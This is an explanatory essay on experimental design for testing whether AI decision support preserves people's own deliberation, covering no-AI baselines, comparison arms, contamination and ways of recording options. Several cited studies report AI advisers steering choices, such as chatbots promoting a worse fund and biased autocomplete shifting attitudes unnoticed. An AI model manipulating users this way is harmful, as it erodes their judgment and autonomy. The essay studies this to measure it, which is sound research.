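# Measuring whether AI decision support preserves people's own deliberation, against a no-AI baseline

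## What is measured and why it needs a no-AI baseline

Decision support is any system that advises or informs a person who still makes the final decision. Examples include hospital software that warns of sepsis and a chatbot that someone asks about a job offer. People usually ask whether such systems improve decisions. Whether users still do their own thinking is a separate question, and answering it takes an experiment with a no-AI baseline, meaning how similar people make the same decisions without the AI.

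In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The experimenters randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. People who talked to the chatbot gave £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those who talked to a human and £30.4 for those who had no adviser. None of these differences was statistically significant.

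The amount a person gives doesn't show how they decided on it. Two donors might both give £30, one after weighing the rent against the value of malaria nets, the other because the chatbot mentioned £30 and it sounded about right. The second donor may have made less use of their deliberative agency, which is a person's capacity to settle a decision by considering options, weighing reasons they can stand behind, and judging for themselves. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes autonomy in nearly the same terms, as people deliberating over their options in light of their own beliefs, desires and commitments, and deciding for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own.

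### The three components

Deliberative agency is a capacity, so experimenters cannot observe it directly and have to look at how people use it. Its components are the option set, the reasons behind the choice, and independent judgment.

The option set is the courses of action a person considers before choosing. A donor who thinks only of keeping everything or giving half has a smaller set than one who also thinks of giving a tenth. Advice can add options, but it can also lead people to stop looking for them sooner. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI guidance can turn open-ended life questions into pathways that look optimised, while people lose sight of the alternatives. Showing that this happens requires counting the options people consider with and without the AI.

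An adviser can also change which reasons influence a choice without arguing for anything. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes an AI system that helps citizens reason about the rules governing AI. One participant picked a question the system had suggested, about a 60-day data retention provision in a chatbot bill, and began to wonder what happened to the data after the 60 days. The system had introduced the topic, although the participant thought of what to ask next. Researchers estimate the weight of such a consideration from people's choices, because people's own explanations may leave out what influenced them.

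Independent judgment covers what a person can do against the advice or without it. It includes rejecting bad advice, withholding judgment when the evidence does not settle the matter, and deciding unaided later on. These abilities can come apart. A doctor might catch most of an AI's errors while working beside it and still diagnose less well on a day when the system is down. (Whether unaided skill is the right standard where the AI is always available is a matter of dispute.)

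### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Take one person, *i*, facing one decision. Let Yᵢ(AI) be what that person would do with the AI, and Yᵢ(no AI) what they would do without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the AI on that person is the difference:

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(AI) − Yᵢ(no AI)

Y might be the size of a gift, the number of options a person considers, or whether they turned down a wrong recommendation (1 if they did, 0 if not).

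Once a donor has talked to the chatbot, no one can observe what that donor would have given without the conversation. Having the same donor decide twice does not solve the problem, because by the second decision they have already thought about the question and may remember the advice.

A before-and-after comparison has a similar problem. Maier and colleagues asked people in the two advice arms (the groups randomly assigned to get advice) for a non-binding preference before the chat. One person changed their figure by £96 between that answer and their final decision after the chat. The chatbot may not have caused the change, because some people change their minds when they have a few more minutes to think. Participants in the no-advice arm gave only a final answer, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds with extra time alone.

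Random assignment lets us estimate the average effect even though we can't observe any individual effect. The example below shows both potential outcomes for four imaginary donors, though in practice we could observe only one for each.

| Donor | Y(AI) | Y(no AI) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 | £20 | +£20 |
| B | £10 | £30 | −£20 |
| C | £25 | £25 | £0 |
| D | £45 | £45 | £0 |
| Average | £30 | £30 | £0 |

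Suppose an experimenter draws two of the four at random to have the AI. If the draw picks A and B, the AI arm averages £25 and the other arm £35, an apparent effect of −£10. If it picks C and D, the apparent effect is +£10. Over all six possible draws the errors cancel and the average is £0, which is the true figure, because each donor is equally likely to land in either arm. In symbols, with E for the average:

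E[Y | assigned to AI] − E[Y | assigned to no AI] = E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(no AI)]

Random assignment rarely produces groups this uneven when each arm has hundreds of people. Large groups can still be uneven when people choose for themselves whether to use an AI, because those who choose it may differ from the rest in confidence, skill or how hard they find the decision.

The table also shows that an average can hide individual changes. The AI moved A and B by £20 each, in opposite directions, and the mean did not change.

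In the donation experiment, people in the chatbot arm gave £4.6 less on average than people in the no-advice arm. The test statistic that Maier and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −£10.3 to +£1.1 for this difference. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect on giving, because the data are also consistent with it cutting gifts by a third.

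Much of what researchers know about AI and agency comes from work without a no-AI baseline. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe potential for each in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Since they often could not see users' values or what users did afterwards, they mainly measured the potential for harm. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants directly. In one set of tests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision for them, and the benchmark scores whether the model pushes back. Both methods can find worrying behaviour by an AI, but neither can establish what the person would have done without it.

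### When influence is a loss

Useful advice sometimes changes people's minds, so a gap between Y(AI) and Y(no AI) is evidence only of influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. If the land really were scrubland, the same conversation would be good advice, even though it changed the person's mind in the same way. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count changed behaviour, deference or lost skill as disempowering in themselves. On their view, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power that matters.

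Philosophers disagree about what turns influence into damage, and the disagreement matters in practice because each account sends the experimenter after different data.

Some accounts of manipulation focus on whether the influence bypasses a person's reasons. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and contrast it with persuasion, which offers reasons a person can examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains why "bypassing" is hard to define. A strict reading covers subliminal messages but misses guilt trips, which people generally notice, while a loose reading includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few would call manipulative. The entry also describes a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a man uses only rational arguments to lead another to despair,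 for the sake of an inheritance. The victim seems manipulated even though his reasoning works throughout.

To test for bypassing, an experimenter has to keep the available reasons fixed and vary something that is not a reason, such as the order of the options or which of several defensible options the AI favours. One trial with expert participants did this. If people's choices change with the variation, the content of the reasons cannot fully explain those choices. Even then, the result calls for some caution, because a recommendation from a reliable adviser is itself evidence.

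Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation and loss of autonomy are different things. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that keeps prompting her to examine her goals and shake off convention. She ends up dropping several old friends to train for a triathlon, and on reflection she approves. Cordula responds to reasons and endorses her motives, so the leading accounts of autonomy count her as autonomous, although the app seems to have manipulated her. If Klenk and Hancock are right, showing that an AI used a manipulative tactic does not establish that anyone lost autonomy, and researchers would have to test for that loss separately.

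A second approach measures competence. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) deals specifically with decision support. It lists skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in a field of expertise, as one of two conditions for autonomy in that field, and it describes two threats to it. The immediate threat is that AI systems seldom signal when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient is not holding their breath during an MRI scan and pause it, but a wrong AI output usually looks just like a right one, so users cannot tell when to check it. The slower threat is deskilling, as people lose practice and confidence in their own judgment. An experiment on competence therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong, to see whether people catch them, and test people again after the AI is removed. Buijsman and colleagues do not treat every loss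 of skill as a problem. For example, a programmer may reasonably accept coding less well alone in order to code better with an assistant.

Their other condition is authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values and preferences that are one's own. Values change all the time, and philosophers have not settled which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. Testing this requires measuring values before and after the decision in both arms, then finding out whether people can recognise the change. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which users' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete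 tool, and most users were unaware of the bias. Failing to notice something does not show that a person is unable to notice it, so to test Buijsman and colleagues' condition, an experimenter would also have to show people their earlier and later answers and ask what they make of the difference.

The remaining account relies on endorsement. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) brings a related idea closer to a measurement. It asks whether a person, judging by their preferences at a chosen later time T, would rather have revised the path they took, and it sets a tolerance for how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. The answer depends on the choice of T and on which parts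 of the path count as open to revision.

A well-known weakness of endorsement as a measure is that an AI that shaped someone's values may also have shaped their later approval. Checking that approval against a further approval raises the same problem again. Experimenters can reduce the problem by telling participants how the AI was trying to influence them before asking whether they stand by their decision. They also have to ask participants in the no-AI arm whether they stand by theirs. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages drafted by an AI, one of whom wrote "it wasn't me". But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so without a baseline we can't tell how much of the regret the AI caused.

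### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they felt in control can't replace a no-AI baseline, though it would be far cheaper. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an autocomplete assistant that took one side. In 19 interviews, writers reported feeling fully in control because they could always edit the text. One denied being influenced because they had turned down some suggestions. Another admitted that they wouldn't have thought of "misinformation" and "hate speech" unprompted. Yet logs from 1,291 writing sessions showed that people with the assistant wrote about a narrower and systematically different set of topics than people without it. The size of the effect may not be the same with ordinary tools, because the assistant used an older, GPT-3-based model and was deliberately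 made opinionated. The interviews and logs also came from different groups of writers. Still, people using almost any assistant could feel in control for the same reason, because they can edit or refuse its suggestions even though they don't choose which ones appear.

A more basic difficulty is that a person would have to know what they would have done without the AI to say accurately whether it influenced their decision. Nobody observed that outcome, Yᵢ(no AI), and the person has no special access to it.

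People's perceptions of an AI and their behaviour can each change without the other. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalising an AI's advice changed people's behaviour without detectably changing how they rated the AI. One group did report feeling more influenced, but recognising the influence did not appear to help them resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. In the donation experiment, people rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser, but the two groups' donations did not differ significantly.

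Felt control is still worth recording because people care about it and it may affect whether they keep using a system. But it should be reported separately, and both arms should be asked the same questions wherever they make sense. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading court judgments, measured perceived control with a questionnaire and does not claim to show that users could detect errors or rely on the tool appropriately. Satisfaction ratings are an even worse substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline, so a developer who trained a system on those ratings could be rewarding the behaviour that an agency test is meant to detect.

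## Choosing the comparison group and keeping it free of AI

In the donation experiment, people in the chatbot arm had more information than people in the no-advice arm, but also more time and a chance to think again. If two such arms differ, an experimenter can't tell which of these caused the difference. Other comparison arms can help separate their effects.

| Comparison arm | What people in it get | What the gap between this arm and the AI arm measures |
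|---|---|---|
| No help | The decision and nothing else | The whole effect of having the AI, including extra time and second thoughts |
| No help, equal time, second look | The same time as AI users, and a chance to revise a first answer | What the AI adds to thinking again |
| Static information sheet | The main facts the AI would supply, on a fixed page | What conversation and recommendations add to the facts |
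| Web search | A search engine without AI answers | The effect of replacing ordinary research with AI |
| Human adviser | A chat with a person who has the same information and goal | Whether an AI influences people differently from a human |
| Random or placebo advice | A recommendation that carries no information, presented like the real one | What the content of the advice adds to the mere fact of being advised |
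| AI with the opposite lean | The same AI, set to favour another option | How far choices follow whichever option the AI favours |

A plain no-help arm is the easiest to run, but people can reconsider a decision without help, and that is also deliberation. To find out what the AI adds, experimenters need an arm in which people record an answer, think for about as long as the AI users spend chatting, and then answer again. Because this arm holds time equal, comparisons with it will miss the effect if the AI mainly leads people to decide in two minutes instead of ten. A trial with enough participants should therefore include both the plain and the time-matched arms.

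Outside the laboratory, few people make decisions without help. Someone considering a job offer without a chatbot might search the web or call a friend. An employer deciding whether to introduce an AI system should compare it with whatever the staff use now. If they use web search, the comparison group may not be free of AI, because search engines often show AI-written answers above the links. Experimenters have to turn these answers off or provide a search tool without them.

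The opposite-lean arm suits decisions with several defensible options. The experimenter randomly sets which option the AI favours, called its assigned lean, and checks whether people's choices follow it. If they do, the AI has influence, but without a no-AI arm the experimenter can't tell what people would have chosen on their own.

### Comparing one AI interface with another

Developers often test a new interface against an old one. Suppose people consider 2.5 options on average with the new version and 2 with the old. The new version looks better for deliberation, but people with no AI might consider four options, in which case both versions narrow the choice, or one and a half, in which case both widen it. The algebra is the same for any outcome Y and any two interfaces A and B:

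E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)] = (E[Y(A)] − E[Y(no AI)]) − (E[Y(B)] − E[Y(no AI)])

The baseline cancels out, so the gap between the interfaces carries no information about it.

An experiment on investing shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Because of the fees, one fund paid more however the index moved. Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better fund. In the AI arms, the chatbot promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. Some investors saw a neutral "AI advisor", while others learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice.

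| Adviser | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The two chatbots differ by less than three percentage points in either column, and neither difference is statistically significant. Compared with no advice, though, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. A team that compared only the chatbots might miss these effects. Averaging the results for the two promotions would also hide them, because the average is about 61%, close to the figure for people who got no advice.

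Greubel and colleagues ran their arms one after another on different weekdays, so they did not randomly assign participants to receive advice or no advice. Adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed the estimates. They did randomize which fund the chatbot promoted, and the gap between those groups alone is more than 50 points.

A no-AI arm can also keep researchers from mistaking the weaker of two AI interfaces for a harmful one. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which players of a game received either "action signals" or "attention signals". Action signals helped more with the immediate decision, while attention signals also improved play in the moves that followed. Both groups did better than players with no AI.

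Studies of learning have the same difficulty. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that several of them compare AI with note-taking, human tutoring or in-class exercises. These studies estimate AI's value relative to an alternative that might be very good or very poor.

### Why before-and-after designs need a control

In many experiments, participants record a judgment before seeing any advice, called the pre-advice answer, and researchers then measure how far the final answer has moved from it. Some of that movement can come from the extra time to think or from a change in the person's standards between the two answers.

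Those standards can shift over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, which the researchers did not know they would see again. In the revised version of the paper, the average rating of the human-written idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01).

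That interval includes zero, so the study is weak evidence that ratings drift upwards in general, but better evidence that individual judgments are noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that the change was more than measurement error.

The repeated idea also changed the study's result. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to select the next set of ideas. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted each researcher's change on the unchanged, repeated idea from that researcher's change on the AI ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

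Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the AI) − (after − before, without it)

The subtraction works only if the two changes would have been equal had the AI had no effect. When each person rates one human-written idea twice, it is hard to know whether ratings of AI-generated ideas would have drifted by the same amount. A randomly assigned control arm that answers twice is safer, because its members should drift and reconsider about as much as people in the AI arm.

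*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes an experiment by Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger that has part of this design. People with leadership experience valued a warehouse, estimated the chance that a job candidate was exceptional, and decided whether to continue a troubled project. In the first two cases, the treatment arm answered, read pre-written AI advice and could then revise, while the control arm gave a single answer without advice. In the third case, both arms answered, saw the same advice and could revise.

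The advice is sound in the first two cases and misleading in the third. There, it recommends spending another $10 million on a launch that forecasters expect to lose money, on the grounds that $90 million has already been spent. The main outcome is how far people move towards that recommendation. Rønning's trial can therefore test whether good experiences with AI advice make people more willing to accept bad advice later.

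This design is less suited to measuring the AI's effect on deliberation. If leaders in the treatment arm value the warehouse more accurately, some of the improvement could come from having a second look, which the control arm did not get. In the third case everyone sees the advice, so there is no baseline without AI for the revised answer. An extra arm that could revise all three answers without advice would fix both problems.

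Leaders give their first answer to the third case before getting advice on it, but the advice on earlier cases may already have influenced that answer. Rønning's analysis plan rightly leaves this answer out of the main analysis, because adjusting for it could remove part of the effect that the trial is meant to find.

Rønning planned to recruit at least 200 leaders but ended up with 102, 53 in the treatment arm and 49 in the control arm. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.55 standard deviations or larger. Under the registration, a null result would count as insufficient evidence. The entry listed no results when last updated in November 2026.

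### Assigning people or decisions

In a between-person design, each participant works either with the AI or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) used this design in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Such designs are easy to interpret, but they need many participants because people differ widely for reasons unrelated to AI.

In a within-person design, each participant makes a randomly chosen set of decisions with the AI and the rest without it. Researchers have also randomised case by case in courts. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel out and the trial can be smaller. The danger is that working with the AI changes how people later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports this effect after only brief use.

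In a crossover design, half the participants work with the AI first and then without it, and the other half do the reverse. This removes the effects of practice and fatigue, which affect both halves equally, but it does not remove carry-over from using the AI. Suppose the AI raises scores by 10 points and having used it lowers later unaided scores by 6. The difference between aided and unaided scores is then 16 points for people who start with the AI and 10 for people who start without it. The crossover estimate averages the two and gets 13 instead of 10.

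Comparing only the first half of the session gives the correct 10, because nobody has switched yet. An experimenter who suspects carry-over can make that the main analysis, but then loses most of the savings in sample size. A between-person design is usually better for questions about independent judgment, because carry-over is one of the things being studied.

### Access to AI and use of AI

Experimenters can randomly assign access to an AI, but they usually can't control who uses it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates randomised access from observed use for this reason. In a pilot study, students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the study could not show that AI caused the gap.

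An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. It keeps the benefit of random assignment and estimates the effect of offering the AI. Comparing users with non-users would bring back self-selection.

People in the no-AI arm may use AI anyway, which further widens the difference between who was offered AI and who used it. Such use is called contamination, a term from medical trials. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that when controls receive the treatment, the two groups' experiences become more alike and the estimated effect shrinks.

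Suppose using an AI changes some outcome by 20 points. In the AI arm, 90% of people use it, and in the control arm, 25% secretly use it too. The average outcome changes by 0.90 × 20 = 18 points in the AI arm and 0.25 × 20 = 5 points in the control arm, so the experimenter measures a gap of 13 points instead of 20. The table shows how this gap arises.

| Type of person | Share | Uses AI if assigned to the AI arm | Uses AI if assigned to the no-AI arm | Contribution to the gap |
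|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it regardless | 25% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Follows the assignment | 65% | Yes | No | 0.65 × 20 = 13 |
| Never uses it | 10% | No | No | 0 |

Only the people who follow their assignment, known as compliers, behave differently in the two arms. Dividing the gap by their share recovers the effect of use:

complier effect = gap in outcomes ÷ gap in use = 13 ÷ (0.90 − 0.25) = 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20

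This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with random assignment as the instrument for actual use. Medical researchers use it routinely. The protocol for *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention*, a maternal health programme in Madagascar, keeps intention-to-treat as the main analysis and adds this estimate as a secondary one.

The correction assumes that assignment is random and changes how many people use the AI. It also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned, using AI only when told not to. Finally, any AI that control participants use secretly must be similar enough to the official one to count as the same treatment. A control participant who consults a frontier chatbot while the AI arm has a narrow medical tool is receiving a different treatment.

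Assignment must also affect the outcome only by changing AI use. That could fail if people try harder, or less hard, because they are told not to use AI. Suppose the ban raises the control arm's score by 2 points. The gap falls from 13 to 11, and dividing by 0.65 gives about 17 instead of 20, so a 2-point error becomes a 3-point one. The division enlarges random error in the same way.

The experimenter also needs to know how many people used AI. If 25% of controls used it but the experimenter detects only 10%, the estimate becomes 13 ÷ 0.80, or about 16 points. Even with perfect records, the estimate applies only to compliers. The 25% who use AI whatever they are told may be the people whose deliberation has changed most, and the trial provides no data on how they decide without it.

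Contamination is a particular concern when a study aims to show that an AI preserves something, because it makes any harm look smaller. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, call their intention-to-treat estimates conservative because secret AI use among controls would make the benefits look smaller than they are. That is a reasonable defence of a claim that AI helps, but not of a claim that it does no harm. With the rates in the example, a 10-point fall in people's ability to reject bad advice would show up as 6.5 points, so running the experiment carelessly would improve the developer's chance of passing the test.

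### How much contamination to expect

In one of the more carefully documented cases, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem online, some with an AI assistant built into the page. In the AI arm, 84% used the assistant. Participants were told not to leave the page, and the software recorded when they did and saved their answers every minute. Among the controls, 31% left the page at some point.

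People can leave the page without using AI, so Cruces and colleagues examined how the answers changed. They found direct signs of AI use, such as emojis or pasted fragments of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group. For another 7%, the text had grown as abruptly as it did among people using the official assistant. Together these give an estimate that 13% of the control group used AI, which would miss anyone who read an AI's answer on a phone and typed out their own version.

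Among participants with less education, access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations, and the gap in AI use between the arms was 70 percentage points. The corrected effect of using AI is about 1.8 standard deviations, if the estimate of secret use is right.

Other estimates of AI use among online participants vary widely. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of online workers used a language model on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025. Suspected AI use was below 10% on Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, and above 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

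The largest study so far, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found much less AI use. It linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their records of 712,930 completed studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, even though all 408 used it at least weekly and 68% had used it for a study at some point. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

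That 1% is a poor basis for planning a trial of decision support because it averages over every kind of task, including many that people would have little reason to give a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and a serious deliberation experiment is likely to be both. They also could not detect the use of other AI services, which about three quarters of the workers used more than once a month. A pilot with the actual task is a better guide than any of these figures.

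Workers have little financial reason to avoid using AI. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had explicitly banned AI and researchers had decided whether to pay, and all 60 were paid.

Supervision keeps AI out of the comparison group more reliably. Contractor and Reyes brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs, with separate rooms for the two arms, phones put away and proctors watching. About 68% of students used AI when it was allowed, and almost none did when it was forbidden. Even so, students in the AI arm broke the rules more often on the first test, which everyone was supposed to take unaided. If a trial later takes the AI away, researchers have to prevent its use in both arms at that stage.

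In workplaces, contamination can also spread between colleagues. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials in mental health, found that typically about one in eight controls received the treatment. The main causes were clinicians treating patients in both arms and people in different arms talking to each other. To limit this, many trials randomised whole clinics instead of individuals. A hospital testing an AI adviser could similarly randomise wards, though it would need more participants to reach the same precision.

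### When people refuse to work without AI

Some people never enter the comparison. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to repeat its early 2025 experiment on experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). In the original experiment, developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

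METR began a new round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

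The new data suggested that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, since the missing people and tasks are likely the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, so attachment to AI doesn't explain all the refusals.

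Dividing by the gap in use can adjust for participants who break the trial's rules, but not for developers who refuse to take part, because they contribute no data. If people refuse before randomisation, the comparison is still fair but applies only to those who remain. It is worse if people abandon tasks after learning their assignment, because the two arms then no longer contain the same mix of tasks. Experimenters should therefore report completion separately for each arm, as Cruces and colleagues did in their trial, where 64% of the AI arm and 66% of the control arm finished.

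The direction of the bias is harder to guess for deliberation than for speed. People who won't work without AI may be those whose unaided judgment has weakened most, or they may be experts who know which routine tasks to hand over. Experimenters can learn something about everyone who declines by asking them a few questions, including how often they use AI and why they declined.

METR lists several possible changes, including higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also set fixed tasks, which would stop people from withholding the ones they dread. Fixed tasks suit research on deliberation because both arms face the same options and evidence. But they are less realistic, since participants may care less about an invented dilemma than about one of their own.

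### A baseline made up of AI users

Even with perfect compliance, a trial's no-AI arm consists largely of people who use AI the rest of the time. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% reported using ChatGPT at least weekly.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, use the term "LLM spillover" for cases where language models change how participants behave even when none is present. Earlier use of these models may affect the words people choose or the ideas they come up with. People may also write differently because they suspect that the study involves an AI. Rilla and colleagues offer this mostly as a framework for future testing, so the size of the effect on decisions is still unknown.

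Suppose years of using AI have lowered the share of bad recommendations that people reject unaided from 70% to 60%. In a trial today, users of a new system reject 58%. The trial correctly shows a 2-point drop compared with today's users working alone, but it can't detect the earlier 10-point drop. If each new product has to match only the current baseline, unaided judgment could decline a long way while every product passes.

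Today's baseline is still the right one for deciding whether to introduce a particular system now, but it does not measure how people would think in a world without AI.

Supervised sessions prevent participants from using AI but can't undo their existing habits, and they tend to limit a study to people who can travel to a lab. Logging is cheaper. Shen and Tamkin watched a screen recording of every participant in their main study, and Xu and Malkin found that copy-and-paste events were a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Text detectors miss a lot of AI use by comparison. In about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the AI had helped with short answers such as ratings or multiple-choice selections, which leave no prose to inspect.

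Strict precautions against AI use can make the data worse. Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to AI may make participants suspicious and change how they behave. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, answer quality fell. Whatever the rules are, both arms should face the same monitoring; otherwise, the comparison will also measure the effect of being watched.

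Recruiting people who rarely use AI helps limit both secret AI use during the study and the influence of habits formed by earlier use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use was associated with roughly double the odds of using assistance on a study. But light users may differ from everyone else in age, occupation or attitude to technology, so their results may not apply to the people who will use the system. A better plan is to recruit both light and heavy users, record their usage before randomisation, and compare the effect of the AI between the two groups. If the AI reduces deliberation more in light users, one possible reason is that earlier AI use had already changed the heavy users' baseline. Removing suspected cheats afterwards is riskier, because it can remove different kinds of people from each arm.

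Only archived data from before chatbots became common can show the older baseline directly. Researchers might find past decisions in which professionals recorded the options they considered and their reasons, then give the same cases to a new no-AI arm. The old and new groups were not randomly assigned, and training, rules and the people entering the profession may have changed since the original decisions. Old scores can also mislead, since the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study varied so much when rating the same idea twice. Present-day graders should therefore mark the archived and new answers together, without knowing which are which.

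## Measuring which options people consider

A person's choice shows only one of the options they considered. To learn about the rest, experimenters have to ask people or watch them, and both can change how people deliberate.

### Recording the options

The most direct method is to have people list the options they are considering just before they choose, which in the AI arm means after they have used the AI. But the request can make people look for options they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, especially if it sets a minimum. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, asked 20 clinicians to list at least three possible diagnoses for each of a set of difficult published cases, so anyone who would normally have stopped at one or two had to keep going.

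The request may affect the two arms differently. Suppose people normally consider two options alone and four with the AI. If the request adds one option for people working alone but none for AI users, who already have a longer list, the experimenter measures a gap of one option instead of two.

Some experimenters also ask people to list options before seeing the AI's suggestions, so that they can tell which options people later add or drop. However, people who have to think for themselves first may be less prone to the narrowing that the trial is meant to detect, or may anchor on their first answer. In *Investigating the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA*, the protocol for a study of diagnostic software, health workers in one arm submit a list of diagnoses before seeing the software's list, and those in the other arm see the software's list first. A trial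 of ordinary AI use should include people who list nothing beforehand, because people don't have to write a list before using a chatbot.

Thinking aloud can capture options that people reject within seconds. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing thoughts did not change performance on average, but having to explain them improved it. Experimenters should therefore ask people to say what they are thinking, but not why. Even then, talking can compete with the task for attention or prompt extra reflection, as *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* notes in a discussion of doctors' diagnoses. People in the AI arm may also read the AI's options aloud without considering them.

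Search and click logs don't interrupt anyone, though people may search more carefully if they know someone is recording them. Logs also miss options people think of without typing or clicking. The same count can mean different things in the AI and no-AI arms. A single AI reply might list five options that a web user would need several searches to find. AI users would then look less thorough if researchers count queries, but more thorough if they count the options displayed. Ordinary search can also take few queries. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), where people chose between two vehicles, users of ordinary search found correct answers in fewer than four queries on average, and sometimes in one.

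Asking people afterwards which options they considered interferes least with the decision, provided they don't know the question is coming. But people may add, remove or alter thoughts when they look back, as *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* points out. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* found more hindsight bias in students' accounts after a simulation than in what they said during it. AI users might also remember the AI's options as their own.

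A reasonable compromise is to keep logs for everyone and randomly assign half of each arm to list the options they considered before they choose, and the other half only afterwards. If the two halves choose differently, asking for the list beforehand probably affected the decision.

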